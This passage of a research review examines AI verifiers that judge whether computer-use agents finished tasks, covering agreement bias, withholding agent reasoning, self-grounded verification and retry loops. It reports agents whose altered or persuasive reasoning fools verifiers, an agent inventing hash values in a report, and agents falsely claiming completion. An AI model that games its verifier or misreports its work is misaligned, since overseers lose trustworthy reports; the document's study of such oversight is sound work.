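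advantage = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training encourages the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage and discourages it in the rest. If the verifier rewards a share *m* of the attempts, each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − m)/m), and each of the others gets −√(m/(1 − m)). Here is what would happen if 16 of the 64 attempts succeeded and the verifier made mistakes at the measured rates:

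| Verifier | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With responses | 12 | 15 | +1.17 | −0.85 |
| Without responses | 10 | 9 | +1.58 | −0.63 |
| Without responses, four votes | 8 | 5 | +1.95 | −0.51 |

If the verifier saw the agent's responses, most of the attempts it rewarded would be failures. Most of the attempts rewarded by the strictest verifier would be successes, and each would count for more because rewards would be rarer. The eight successes this verifier missed would also be discouraged less strongly. On average, a successful attempt's advantage would exceed a failed one's by 0.88 with responses, 0.97 without them and 1.00 with voting.

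ZeroGUI also skips any task on which all attempts earn the same reward. If every attempt fails and the verifier rejects them all, the agent learns nothing from the task, which does no harm. But if the verifier wrongly approves one attempt, the task stays in training and reinforces only the behaviour in that failed attempt.

The evidence from the trained agents is suggestive but weak. In repeated tests on all of OSWorld, the scores of ZeroGUI's agents had a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and this comparison used only some of the tasks. The 1.6-point gain from withholding the responses could therefore easily be chance. The 3.2-point gap between the verifier that reads responses and the full design is more convincing, but it combines the effects of withholding and voting.

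### What "response" meant

Yang and colleagues never define the responses they withheld. Their notation treats the agent's output at each step as a single sequence of text, called an action. UI-TARS normally writes a short thought before each command and a message when it finishes. The responses could therefore include the reasoning, the commands and the final message.

The verifier's prompt has slots for only the task and the screenshots, which suggests that withholding the responses removed all the text the agent wrote. The test therefore measures the combined effect of removing that text. It can't show that the reasoning caused the false approvals, because a final message announcing success might have caused them by itself.

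### Removing only the reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning. Its verifiers normally received the task, the screenshots, and the agent's thoughts and actions. In one experiment, the researchers removed only the thoughts. Recall fell for every model in the published comparison, by about 13 points for o4-mini, and F1 fell for many. Precision did not improve much.

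The researchers think the verifiers couldn't interpret the actions properly without the reasoning. Their examples make this plausible, because the agents often referred to parts of a page by number. For the action "click('147')", the agent explains in its accompanying thought that 147 is the "Go" button next to a search field. Without that explanation, the verifier has to work out what the agent clicked from the next screenshot. An action log that named each button might restore much of the lost recall without including the agent's opinion of its own work.

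The paper concludes that remedies such as removing the reasoning, or warning the verifier not to trust it, mainly change how strict the verifier is and do not improve discrimination. The results for o4-mini suggest that removal may even have reduced discrimination. If o4-mini had only become stricter, a 13-point fall in recall should have raised its precision from 94% to about 97%. If its precision stayed the same, d′ would have fallen from about 2.4 to 2.1. That difference is too small to be conclusive for one model, but a loss of discrimination would fit the researchers' explanation, since a verifier that misreads actions has lost information.

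Recall fell by about 13 points both in ZeroGUI and with o4-mini when the agent's reasoning was withheld. In ZeroGUI, false approvals also fell by about 40 for every 100 successful runs. The published rates imply that o4-mini made only about 5 false approvals per 100 successful runs when it saw the reasoning, so withholding it could prevent at most about 5. Withholding an agent's statements has little benefit if the verifier already checks them against the screen.

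Differences in how easily models are misled don't explain everything, though. The removal experiment also included Pixtral-12B, which approved 42% of the failures when it could read the reasoning. Its precision had plenty of room to improve, yet the paper describes no large gain in precision for any model.

The labels may have favoured verifiers that read the reasoning. For 500 of the 800 runs, the reference label was GPT-5's verdict, and GPT-5 had read the agent's original reasoning. If that reasoning persuaded GPT-5 to accept a failed run, a verifier that correctly rejected the run would be marked as making a false rejection. One person checked GPT-5's labels on 50 tasks and agreed with all of them. But the scores the paper reports for two other models on the same tasks imply that only two or four of the runs were successes, compared with about 55% of the full set. The check is therefore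 reassuring about how well GPT-5 rejects failures, but it provides little evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises successes.

Withholding the reasoning also prevents misleading reasoning from swaying the verifier, a benefit that tests on ordinary runs don't measure. The same paper found that altering the reasoning, with the actions and screenshots unchanged, could raise false approval rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. A warning in the prompt reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. This matters most in training, where an agent rewarded by a verifier that reads its reasoning could learn to write more persuasive reasoning instead of doing better work.

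### Evidence from an auditor and from single steps

Aggarwal and colleagues say that the agent's chain-of-thought biases their test-time auditor, but none of the comparisons in their appendices tests the auditor with and without it. Their statement is useful as a report of experience, but it doesn't show how large the bias was or whether removing the reasoning made the auditor more accurate.

According to the appendices, the auditor ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the same model as the agent it audited. A model may find reasoning more convincing when it could have written it itself. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a different model caught more problems when auditing software environments, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test whether the same is true of auditing reasoning. If this is the cause of the bias, using a different model as the auditor might reduce it without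 withholding the agent's reasoning.

*Vanguard* (2026) provides stronger evidence that seeing an agent's reasoning can make a judge worse at telling right actions from wrong ones, though it concerns single steps instead of finished tasks. In this system, a small model drafts each action of a web agent, and a judge decides whether to accept the draft or have a larger model write the step. The agent chose the right action 66.6% of the time when the judge saw the screen, the history and the proposed action, but 62.5% when the judge also saw the small model's reasoning. This was slightly below the 63.1% the agent achieved when the judge had no screenshot.

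The researchers kept the share of steps written by the larger model the same in every version, so the drop must come from the judge making worse choices about which drafts to accept, not from accepting more of them. Their explanation is that a fluent justification makes a wrong action more convincing.

Any benefit of withholding the agent's reasoning when judging its next click may not carry over to judging a finished run. Reasoning about the next click is mostly an argument for that click. Over a whole run, the reasoning also records what the agent saw on earlier screens and why it changed its approach, which may help a verifier follow what happened.

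### How the results fit together

Sun, Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much of the effect comes from reasoning rather than actions. In OSReward, their set of 1,019 human-labelled runs, removing only the chain-of-thought lowered the verifiers' average accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing the actions as well lowered it by 7.2 points. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the actions, at least when the reasoning was already gone.

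Removing the chain-of-thought changed 11.6% of the verdicts but lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Since every changed verdict became either right or wrong, these figures imply that about 6.7% of the verdicts became wrong and 4.9% became right. The reasoning therefore misled the verifiers on some runs and helped them on slightly more. Removing the actions too changed 22.7% of the verdicts, of which about 15 points were verdicts that became wrong and 8 points were verdicts that became right.

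These OSReward verifiers received only the last five screenshots of runs that could take 100 steps, so the agent's text was often their only evidence of what happened earlier. ZeroGUI's verifier received every screenshot and relied less on the text. ZeroGUI's agents also worked through the graphical interface, whereas some OSReward runs included command-line work. Both differences would make withholding the text look better in ZeroGUI.

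The labels again somewhat favoured verifiers that saw the full record, because the annotators read every thought and action before judging a run. But three people labelled each run independently. Two senior reviewers then examined any run on which the three disagreed, so several people would have had to miss an error caused by the agent's account.

The studies suggest that withholding reasoning prevents many false approvals when the verifier is easily persuaded and has every screenshot. It is more likely to do harm when the verifier is already careful, has few screenshots, or needs the reasoning to make sense of the action log. The studies therefore don't support a general claim that withholding reasoning makes verifiers more accurate. Part of the benefit may come from withholding the final message, and no one has separated the two effects in runs like ZeroGUI's.

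### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the screenshots, actions, reasoning and final answer independently on the same computer-use runs. Such an experiment needs only two settings for each:

| Input | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The last five | Every one |
| Actions | Withheld | Shown |
| Reasoning | Withheld | Shown |
| Final answer | Withheld | Shown |

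This gives 16 versions of each run. For any measure *M* of the verifier's performance, the average effect of the reasoning is

E = average of [M with reasoning − M without reasoning]

over the eight combinations of the other inputs. The eight separate differences are just as important. They would show, for example, whether reasoning helps a verifier with five screenshots and harms one that has them all.

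Some studies have tested parts of this question. Wang, Gu and colleagues could vary the reasoning shown to their phone judge separately from the number of screenshots, which ranged from 3 to 192, but the judge always saw the actions. Sanayei and colleagues hid the record of a run from Sauron but still showed it the final response. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested all four combinations of including or omitting video and text. Adding actions and reasoning changed agreement by only about 0.03 points, with or without video. However, its models judged code instead of computer-use runs, and the researchers trained a new model for each combination. A trained verifier can learn to work without text that a prompted one would rely on, so the two kinds need separate tests.

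The verifier should give a confidence score as well as a verdict. The researchers could then calculate AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate completed tasks from failed ones without depending on a threshold, and report recall and false approvals separately. They could also compare the versions at equal strictness, as *Vanguard* does. Given Mohammadi's experience, they should run all 16 versions in the same session.

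Separating reasoning from actions takes some care because, in the examples from *Gaming the Judge*, each thought ends by stating the next action. Hiding the action log would therefore hide very little unless the researchers also removed those statements from the thoughts. They could also test a version in which another model describes each step neutrally, without saying how well it went. If this description helped as much as the original reasoning, the useful part of the reasoning would be the context it provides, not the agent's opinion.

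The labels should come from checks of the computer's final state, or from people who have not read the agent's reasoning. Results for tasks that ask for information should be reported separately, because the agent's final answer is part of those tasks.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most existing ones. In OSReward, removing the reasoning on average changed 11.6% of a model's verdicts and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. By the standard formula for paired yes-or-no verdicts, an experiment would need about 2,800 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level. Testing whether withholding reasoning improves training would take more work, because researchers would have to train several agents on each kind of reward to distinguish the effect from chance.

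## Why verifiers approve failed work even without the agent's account

Withholding an agent's reasoning from a verifier can prevent only the errors that the reasoning causes. A verifier that never reads the reasoning may still approve a failed run because it judges too generously or overlooks a detail in the screenshots. Andrade and colleagues studied this excessive generosity in a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They call it agreement bias, the tendency of vision-language models to approve the agent behaviour they are shown.

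### How large the bias is

The study used about 1,300 runs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites where many tasks depend on pictures, and succeeded in 47% of them. UI-TARS-1.5 attempted OSWorld and succeeded in 22%. Each verifier labelled every run a success, a partial success or a failure, and partial successes counted as failures. The benchmarks' scripts supplied the true outcomes. Repairing the VisualWebArena scripts raised their agreement with human labels on another set of runs from 85% to 98%.

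Every model approved many failures. The false approval rate ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while recall stayed between 80% and 96%. Andrade and colleagues also report the average difference between the verdict and the true outcome:

bias = (1 − s) × false approval rate − s × false rejection rate

The agent's true success rate on OSWorld was 22%. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 37% of the failures and rejected 3% of the successes, so it would have reported a success rate of 50%. Its bias was therefore 0.78 × 0.37 − 0.22 × 0.03, or about 28 percentage points.

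These verifiers saw the task, every screenshot and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, so the reasoning can't explain their bias toward approving failed work. Their instructions were not to assume that the work was correct and to give the screenshots the most weight. The action that ends a run might explain a little of the bias, because it can include an answer or a reason for stopping.

Verdicts clustered at the favourable end almost regardless of how the study asked for them. It tried 28 ways, including numerical scores, lettered options and reworded or reordered criteria. Asking for a plain yes or no was worse than offering three labels. On VisualWebArena, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's false approvals from 53% to 64%, probably because the model had no label for a doubtful run. Models hardly ever chose "uncertain" when they had the option.

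Short failed runs were the hardest to catch. On OSWorld, three models approved on average 59% of failed runs of up to 10 steps, but only 11% of those longer than 30 steps. In the longer runs, the agent had often made visible mistakes, such as opening irrelevant applications or deleting files. This is a reason to expect failures to become harder to catch as agents improve, since a better agent's failures look more like competent work. On the other hand, the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest of them made the fewest false approvals.

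### Why more deliberation did not remove it

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same runs with increasing amounts of deliberation:

| Method | False approvals, VisualWebArena | False approvals, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written reasoning | 56% | 40% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 53% | 37% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of eight verdicts | 52% | 38% |
| Built-in thinking mode, maximum budget | 45% | 27% |
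| Thinking mode, majority of eight verdicts | 45% | 29% |

Thinking longer helped, but the verifiers still missed more than a quarter of the OSWorld failures and almost half of the VisualWebArena failures. One reason is that the models used their reasoning to justify the run. In one case, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched, opened the first result and put it in the cart, without comparing prices or checking out. The verifier wrote several steps of reasoning and approved the run.

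Majority voting failed because the model's most common verdict on many failed VisualWebArena runs was "success". When the model judged a failed run repeatedly, only 48% of its verdicts were correct on average.

Andrade and colleagues also asked for confidence scores and tried to correct them with Platt scaling, a standard method that converts scores into probabilities using runs with known outcomes. But 74% of the runs scored in the top tenth of the scale, so the scores did little to separate them, and false approvals fell only from 63% to 60%. Estimating confidence from eight sampled verdicts per run reduced false approvals more, from 59% to 32% on the test runs, but recall also dropped from 92% to 77%. This correction made the verifier stricter but no better at telling failures from successes, since d′, a measure of discrimination, was about 1.2 both before and after.

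### Describing success before looking at the run

The same models could usually describe how to do a task properly if nobody showed them a run. Andrade and colleagues suspect that this knowledge goes unused during judging, perhaps because training on human ratings teaches models to please. Their remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two calls:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people typically accomplish such tasks.
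2. The model receives the task, the whole run and its own description, and gives a verdict. The prompt warns it that parts of the description may not apply.

With *g* for the goal, *s*₀ for the first screenshot, τ for the run and *k* for the description, the two calls sample from

k ~ P(k | g, s₀), then verdict ~ P(verdict | g, τ, k).

The first call doesn't include the run τ, so the model can't fit its standard of success to what the agent did. In the shopping case, the description included comparing prices, and the verifier rejected the run because the agent hadn't compared any.

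Describing success before judging the run helps mainly when the model writes the description in a separate call that doesn't include the run. When the model wrote the description and the verdict in a single call, false approvals on VisualWebArena were 51%, compared with 53% without any description. Using two separate calls with essentially the same prompts reduced them to 33%, and a prompt written specially for the first call reduced them to 29%. These results cast some doubt on the ZeroGUI prompt, which also asks for a description of success first but includes the screenshots from the start. The Universal Verifier had the same problem when one call both wrote the rubric and scored the run.

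The method helped every model in the study. These are some of the results over both benchmarks:

| Model | False approvals, before | False approvals, after | Recall, before | Recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 46% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

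Part of this again comes from greater strictness. On the VisualWebArena test runs where recalibration had left d′ at 1.2, self-grounded verification raised it to about 1.5, a real gain in discrimination. On OSWorld, the published figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply that d′ rose only from 2.2 to 2.3. The OSWorld runs included only about 80 successes, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the method mainly made this verifier stricter there.

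The extra call takes little compute because it contains one screenshot instead of the whole run. A weaker model can write the description almost as well, and giving the verifier web search instead did not reduce false approvals. The larger drawback is lower recall. Some of that drop comes from the benchmark's leniency, because its scripts accept an agent that buys the first search result if that product happens to be the cheapest. The benchmark counts a verifier as wrong if it rejects such a run for lack of a price comparison, though a careful user might agree with the verifier.

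### Details the verifier does not see

Even with a good description of success, a verifier can approve failed work because it misreads the screen. Andrade and colleagues attribute most of the remaining false approvals to weak perception. In one run, both the agent and the verifier miscounted the objects in a picture. In another, the verifier noticed that the agent had never submitted a required comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted the red keys in an image and written the comment in the wrong place. To catch the misplaced comment, the verifier would have needed to know which of several small buttons the agent had clicked.

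On a desktop, windows also cover each other. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 181 Windows tasks, most of which involve two or more applications. In one, the agent has to crop a logo to a square in a drawing program and email it to a colleague. The benchmark breaks each feasible task into an average of about five checkpoints, such as "the photo is resized to square". A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides from the record of the run whether the agent reached each one.

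To test this judge, two people graded runs of 100 tasks with 518 checkpoints. Cohen's kappa between the judge and their consensus was 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for the final result. Disagreements came mainly from ambiguous screens rather than faulty logic. The judge wrongly approved work when the action history suggested success but another window hid the actual state. It wrongly rejected work when the agent reached the required state only briefly before minimising or switching the window. For example, in the logo task, the email program could cover the cropped image before any screenshot showed it clearly.

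The two errors need different remedies. More frequent screenshots would help catch a state that appears and vanishes between two frames, but not a window that stays covered. The verifier can see that window only if the agent or a live-state check brings it to the front.

### High agreement alongside low precision

A kappa of 0.87 is hard to reconcile with the best-known negative result on these verifiers. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks, had experts label them, and tested 12 judges against those labels. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of each judge's approvals were wrong.

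Some of the gap comes from using precision as the measure, because precision falls when agents succeed less often. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. If 30% of the runs succeeded, which is plausible given that the experts' success rates ranged from 0% to 55% by agent and benchmark, these figures imply that it wrongly approved about 15% of failed runs and had a kappa of about 0.64. With the same error rates, its precision would be 84% on agents that succeed in half of their runs and 49% on agents that succeed in 15%. At a 30% success rate, a precision of 70% therefore indicates a verifier that is mediocre but better than guessing.

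The tasks account for more of the gap. A *WindowsWorld* checkpoint is a single observable fact, whereas a web task may have several requirements that the judge must identify itself. Agents also fail most *WindowsWorld* tasks, and the best one completed about 20%. On the multi-application tasks, Gemini 3 Pro missed the first checkpoint in 39% of its runs and passed the first but missed the second in another 22%. Once an agent has failed to open the email program, the judge can easily mark all later checkpoints about the email as unmet, and each one adds to the agreement.

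The labels differ too. The *WindowsWorld* annotators graded checkpoints from the record of the run, while the experts in *AgentRewardBench* could also consult the website when the screenshots were not enough. If a file was never saved but the screen suggested it was, the *WindowsWorld* annotators and judge could make the same mistake, which would count as agreement. In one subset of *AgentRewardBench*, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs, a kappa of about 0.78, which is lower than the *WindowsWorld* judge's agreement with its annotators.

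Lù and colleagues also limited their own judges to the agent's actions and reasoning and a view of the last page, either as a screenshot or as a text listing of its elements. The last page seems to have had little influence. A judge based on GPT-4o mini reached 60.7% precision with no view of the page and 64.5% with the final screenshot.

Their error analysis shows which mistakes might disappear if the verifier saw all the screenshots and none of the agent's reasoning. In one run, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a shop page but wrote in its reasoning that the item was in the second row, and the verifier accepted this. In another, the agent claimed in its reasoning to have applied a search filter after several failed attempts.

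Other mistakes would probably remain even if the judge never saw the agent's account. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box only added it to the cart, and the judge counted this as a purchase. Another agent found the driving time the user wanted, then reported that the task was impossible. The judge saw the time on the screen and approved the run. In both cases the judge had the relevant facts but did not compare them with the exact request. A separate description of success might catch this kind of error.

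Judges have since exceeded the 70% precision limit. On the VisualWebArena runs in *AgentRewardBench*, the best of the original judges reached 64.8% precision. Andrade and colleagues later reached 73% on the same runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% with OpenAI's o4-mini, giving both models every screenshot. Self-grounded verification raised these to 80% and 86%. They note that many of the failures in this set are easy to spot because software bugs left agents stuck in loops or on error pages.

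### Using a different model as the verifier

A verifier built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, as in the miscounted picture. In the audits by Aggarwal and colleagues, a different model found extra problems, which offers some support for using a different model as the verifier. But those audits concerned software set-ups, not finished tasks, and the builder's own model also caught all the critical issues. The advantage could therefore be small when judging whether a task is complete, since one serious fault decides the verdict.

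Andrade and colleagues tested verification of finished tasks and found little benefit from using a verifier from a different model family than the agent's. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged VisualWebArena runs by two agents, one built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and the other on GPT-4o. The agents had similar success rates, 33% and 31%, and the verifier approved 37% of the failures in both cases, showing no sign of favouring the agent from its own family.

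The relative strength of the verifier and the agent mattered more than whether they came from the same company. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 58% of the GPT-4o agent's failures and 72% of those by an agent built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 53% of that second agent's failures, and GPT-4.1, from another company, approved 48%. Replacing a verifier with an equally strong one from another company therefore changed little, and a vote among models that all lean towards approval can't be expected to correct that bias.

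Combining models earlier in the process was more useful. When three models from different families each wrote a description of success and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the runs against all three, false approvals fell from 29% to 24%, while recall fell from 84% to 82%. Different models may list different requirements even if they are equally lenient when judging a run.

### When every step has to succeed

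Demanding more proof to correct a verifier that approves too easily can go badly wrong, as *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. It divides the judgement among four agents. A selector picks the milestones of a run, such as opening the camera and taking the photo. A verifier checks each milestone from the screenshots before and after the step, along with the action and text of the agent being judged. A reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence, and a judge gives the verdict.

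With Qwen3-VL-235B, the full system had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 82.3% on 1,409 runs from phones, computers and websites, of which 700 were successes. When the judge was removed and a run was approved only if every milestone passed, precision was 89.7% and recall fell to 5.0%. By these figures, the strict rule approved about 35 of the 700 successes and 4 of the 709 failures, while the full system approved about 576 and 45. The strict rule made fewer false approvals because it approved very few runs, and its approvals were no more likely to be correct.

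When a run must pass every milestone, the probabilities of passing each one multiply, as with ZeroGUI's unanimous votes. A successful run with a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent milestones passes them all 43% of the time. By the same calculation, a recall of 5% would mean that each milestone passes 69% of the time. The failures need not all be verifier mistakes, because an agent can miss a button, notice and try again. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the low recall to such recoverable errors, which the strict rule treats as fatal even when the final result is right.

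When the verifier examined every step instead of selected milestones, precision fell to 79.7%, because many small correct actions outweighed the one that had ruined the result. Telling the verifier in advance what each milestone should achieve made it stricter about failures. The published figures imply that this reduced the share of failures it approved from about 16% to about 6%, but recall also fell from 90.0% to 82.3%. This is the same tradeoff as in self-grounded verification, applied to single steps.

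Some models are too strict without any such rule. Li, Wu and colleagues also ran a version of ZeroGUI's method that showed each model only the last two screenshots. Qwen3-VL-30B approved 74.9% of the successful runs, while GPT-5-mini approved 2.9% of the same runs. A prompt that stops one model from approving failed runs could make another too strict to be useful, so developers need to measure both false approvals and false rejections again whenever they change the model.

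## Whether a verifier's feedback gets agents to finish the task

Rejecting an unfinished run is useful only if the agent can understand the objection and fix the problem without disturbing the work it has already finished. A verifier's accuracy therefore can't show whether its feedback helps. To measure that, researchers have to give the feedback to an agent and count how many more tasks it finishes, and few have done so with proper controls.

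### The auditing loop in Gym-Anything

Aggarwal and colleagues run their auditor every time the agent signals that it has finished. In the invented PDF export, the loop might go like this:

1. The agent clicks Save and signals that the task is complete.
2. The auditor receives the task and every screenshot, but not the agent's reasoning.
3. The auditor notices that the export dialog showed the Downloads folder. It writes an explanation of what is missing, namely a PDF in the Board folder.
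4. The system passes this explanation to the agent and prompts it to continue.
5. The agent exports the report again, this time to Board, and claims completion. The auditor reviews the longer run.

They tested the loop on their 200 long tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent and a limit of 2,000 steps. The agent passed 23 tasks (11.5%) without the auditor and 28 (14.0%) with it.

A gain of five tasks out of 200 could easily be chance. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 9. A paired comparison could be more sensitive because both agents attempted the same tasks. But even if the audited agent passed all 23 tasks that the original agent passed, plus five more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

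The gain is also small relative to the number of runs auditing could have helped. Without the auditor, the agent averaged about 1,300 steps, so at most 65% of its runs can have reached the 2,000-step limit. At least 70 runs must have ended earlier, and at most 23 of those passed, so at least 47 failed with steps remaining. If most of these failed runs ended in a completion claim, the auditor produced a net gain on at most about one in nine of them.

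Gemini 3 Flash served as the agent, the auditor and the scorer. The scorer had a checklist and privileged facts about each task, which makes it more reliable than the auditor. But if both misread a screen the same way, the auditor's objections could steer the agent towards results that look right to this model but are wrong. A scorer that wrongly passed one failed run in 40 would add four or five passes, as many as the whole gain. Such errors would cancel out if they were equally common with and without auditing, but nobody has checked whether they were.

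An agent can also answer an objection by making something up. In one task on Autopsy, a digital forensics program, an agent followed the right procedure but put invented hash values in its report instead of copying those on the screen. The scorer has a separate list of integrity checks for this kind of shortcut, and failing one reduces the score to zero. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report whether audited agents took more shortcuts than others.

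### Would "keep going" have worked as well?

Unlike an unaudited agent, an audited one learns what is missing and gets another chance to work. Aggarwal and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that was only told to continue, so the 2.5-point difference could come from either the feedback or the extra chance.

This gap matters because they found that a generic reminder recovered many omissions when an agent was building their software environments. That agent also stopped too early, perhaps because it lost track of its instructions after hundreds of thousands of tokens. Whenever it stopped, they told it to reread the guidelines and checklists and complete anything it had skipped, without giving it any information about the particular run. They still needed an auditor for the environments, but being reminded may account for part of what the auditor achieved on finished tasks.

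Extra steps alone can also raise the pass rate. Raising the step limit from 500 to 2,000 increased the average run from roughly 400 steps to 1,300 and the pass rate from 7.5% to 11.5%. The audited and unaudited agents had the same limit, but the audited agent probably took more steps because it continues after a rejection.

Using a better agent helped much more than adding an auditor. GPT-5.4 passed 27.5% of the same tasks without auditing, at about $18 per run compared with $16 for Gemini 3 Flash. It averaged only 242 steps, so most of its failures probably ended well before the step limit. That would make it a better test of auditing, but Aggarwal and colleagues report auditing results only for Gemini 3 Flash.

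### One retry on a Mac

In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) report a much larger gain. They wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in macOS applications, 1,260 in all. Some are as simple as opening the calendar, and others take several steps, such as filtering the App Store for free apps and opening the first result.

Sumyk and Kosovan tested five vision-language models as verifiers with three agents: OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer use tool and UI-TARS. The verifier saw the task and the final screenshot, answered "done" or "not done", and gave a short reason. After a "not done", the agent received the reason and tried once more from the current state of the computer.

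Success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms, and by as much as 61% for one combination. A 27% relative gain would take an agent from 30% to 38%, or from 60% to 76%. The absolute success rates appear only in a bar chart, which makes the result hard to compare with the 2.5 points in Gym-Anything. The agents with the lowest initial success rates gained the most, as expected, since they had more failures to repair.

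The verifiers were not very accurate. They agreed with human labels 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the verifier and the agent, while random guessing would agree about 50% of the time. Of the five verifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 69% to 73%, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, was the least accurate, at 52% to 61%.

Yet every verifier raised the success rate, including LLaVA, which suggests that much of the gain came from the retry itself. A verifier that rejected runs at random would still give many failed runs a second attempt, and some of those attempts would succeed regardless of its feedback. The more accurate commercial models produced the largest gains, so the quality of the verdict or the explanation probably mattered too. Sumyk and Kosovan didn't test a retry without feedback, which would show how much of the gain came from retrying alone.

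The tasks suit this method. Most of the examples end in something visible, such as an open window, so a single screenshot can often show whether the agent finished. A screenshot couldn't show this if the result were a file in a closed folder. The tasks are also safe to repeat, so if the verifier wrongly rejects a run that opened the calendar, the agent can just open it again.

### Agents that can't use the objection

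*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu et al., 2026) builds completion checks into an agent that runs on much stronger models. The agent first turns the task into a list of criteria that should be visible on the screen, and checks them at every step. When it considers all of them met, a separate call to the same model reviews the original instruction, the current screen and the recent steps. This judge accepts only direct visual evidence for each criterion, including confirmation that the agent saved or sent what the task required. If the judge rejects the claim, the agent receives feedback on which evidence is missing.

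With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full system solved 71.7% of OSWorld's tasks. Without the criteria and the judge, it solved 68.8%, a difference of about ten tasks out of 361. Adding the same component to another agent, CoAct-1, raised its success rate by 3.8 points on a subset of OSWorld. Both gains are about as large as Gym-Anything's. They also don't isolate the effect of the feedback, because the list of criteria guides the agent throughout the run, well before the judge evaluates anything.

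*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) found no such benefit for models small enough to run on a user's own hardware. Lee and Choi adapted Han and colleagues' judge so that Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B checked its own completion claims. They prompted it to prefer false rejections to false approvals. After a rejection, the agent had to wait for one step. Its next prompt included the reason, a description of the missing evidence, and an instruction not to stop again until that evidence was visible.

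The success rate on OSWorld was 35.3% without the verifier and 34.2% with it. The drop is too small to prove harm, but the verifier didn't help. After 73.4% of rejections, the agent claimed completion again. In 75.9% of cases, it went on to fail the task.

The verifier was also far more lenient than instructed, so telling a weak model to be strict evidently isn't enough to make it strict. The agent claimed completion on 229 tasks, of which 112 had failed. By Lee and Choi's count, the verifier accepted the claim on 95 of those 112, a false approval rate of 85%. When it did object, the agent usually ignored the objection.

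Model size may not be the whole explanation. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of requirements, each marked as pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier's decision can change the mark. If progress stalls, the system uses the recorded evidence to decide whether to replan, retry, run another check or ask a person for help. With Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model than Lee and Choi's, this system raised success on OSWorld from 27.0% to 46.9%. Wu and colleagues' own version of VLAA-GUI reached 40.2% with the same model.

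Small models can therefore benefit from frameworks that include verification, but these frameworks also add planning and other tools, which may account for most of the gain. With MiniMax-M3, a much stronger model, StructAgent's improvement was only 3.7 points (75.2% to 78.9%).

### Stopping an agent without telling it why

When an agent claims completion, CANDID's own stop check has it choose its next action four more times from the same point, without a verifier or written feedback. The system accepts the claim only if the agent chooses to stop every time. If the agent chooses to click, type or wait even once, the system discards the claims of completion and carries out one of the other actions.

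In the PDF export, four of the five answers might be to stop, and the fifth might be to open the Board folder. The agent would then open the folder, and the next screenshot would show that the file isn't there.

Lee and Choi used this check alone, without CANDID's other component for breaking repetitive loops, on OpenCUA-7B. These are averages over the 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps:

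| | No check | Majority must agree to stop | All must agree to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 26.1% | 27.2% | 30.6% |
| False completion claims | 241 | 232 | 172 |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 19 | 29 | 65 |

The unanimous rule prevented about 70 false claims but produced only about 16 more successes. Many of the other runs continued until they ran out of steps. That may still be an improvement for the user, because an agent that runs out of steps doesn't report success.

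This is the closest thing available to the control missing from Gym-Anything and *Are We Done Yet?*. The agent's success rate rose by 4.5 points even though nobody told it what was wrong. However, the check also gave the agent a specific next action, which the agent had thought of itself, rather than just telling it to continue. The check works only when the agent has some doubt. Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with itself in 88% of cases and rarely offered a very different alternative, so Lee and Choi didn't use the stop check with that model.

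With both components, CANDID raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 35.3% to 38.8%. The stop check overrode at least one completion claim on 85 tasks, and 18 of those tasks eventually succeeded. Some of the 18 may already have been complete when the agent first tried to stop, so the check repaired at most about one in five of the failures it caught.

### How false rejections add up

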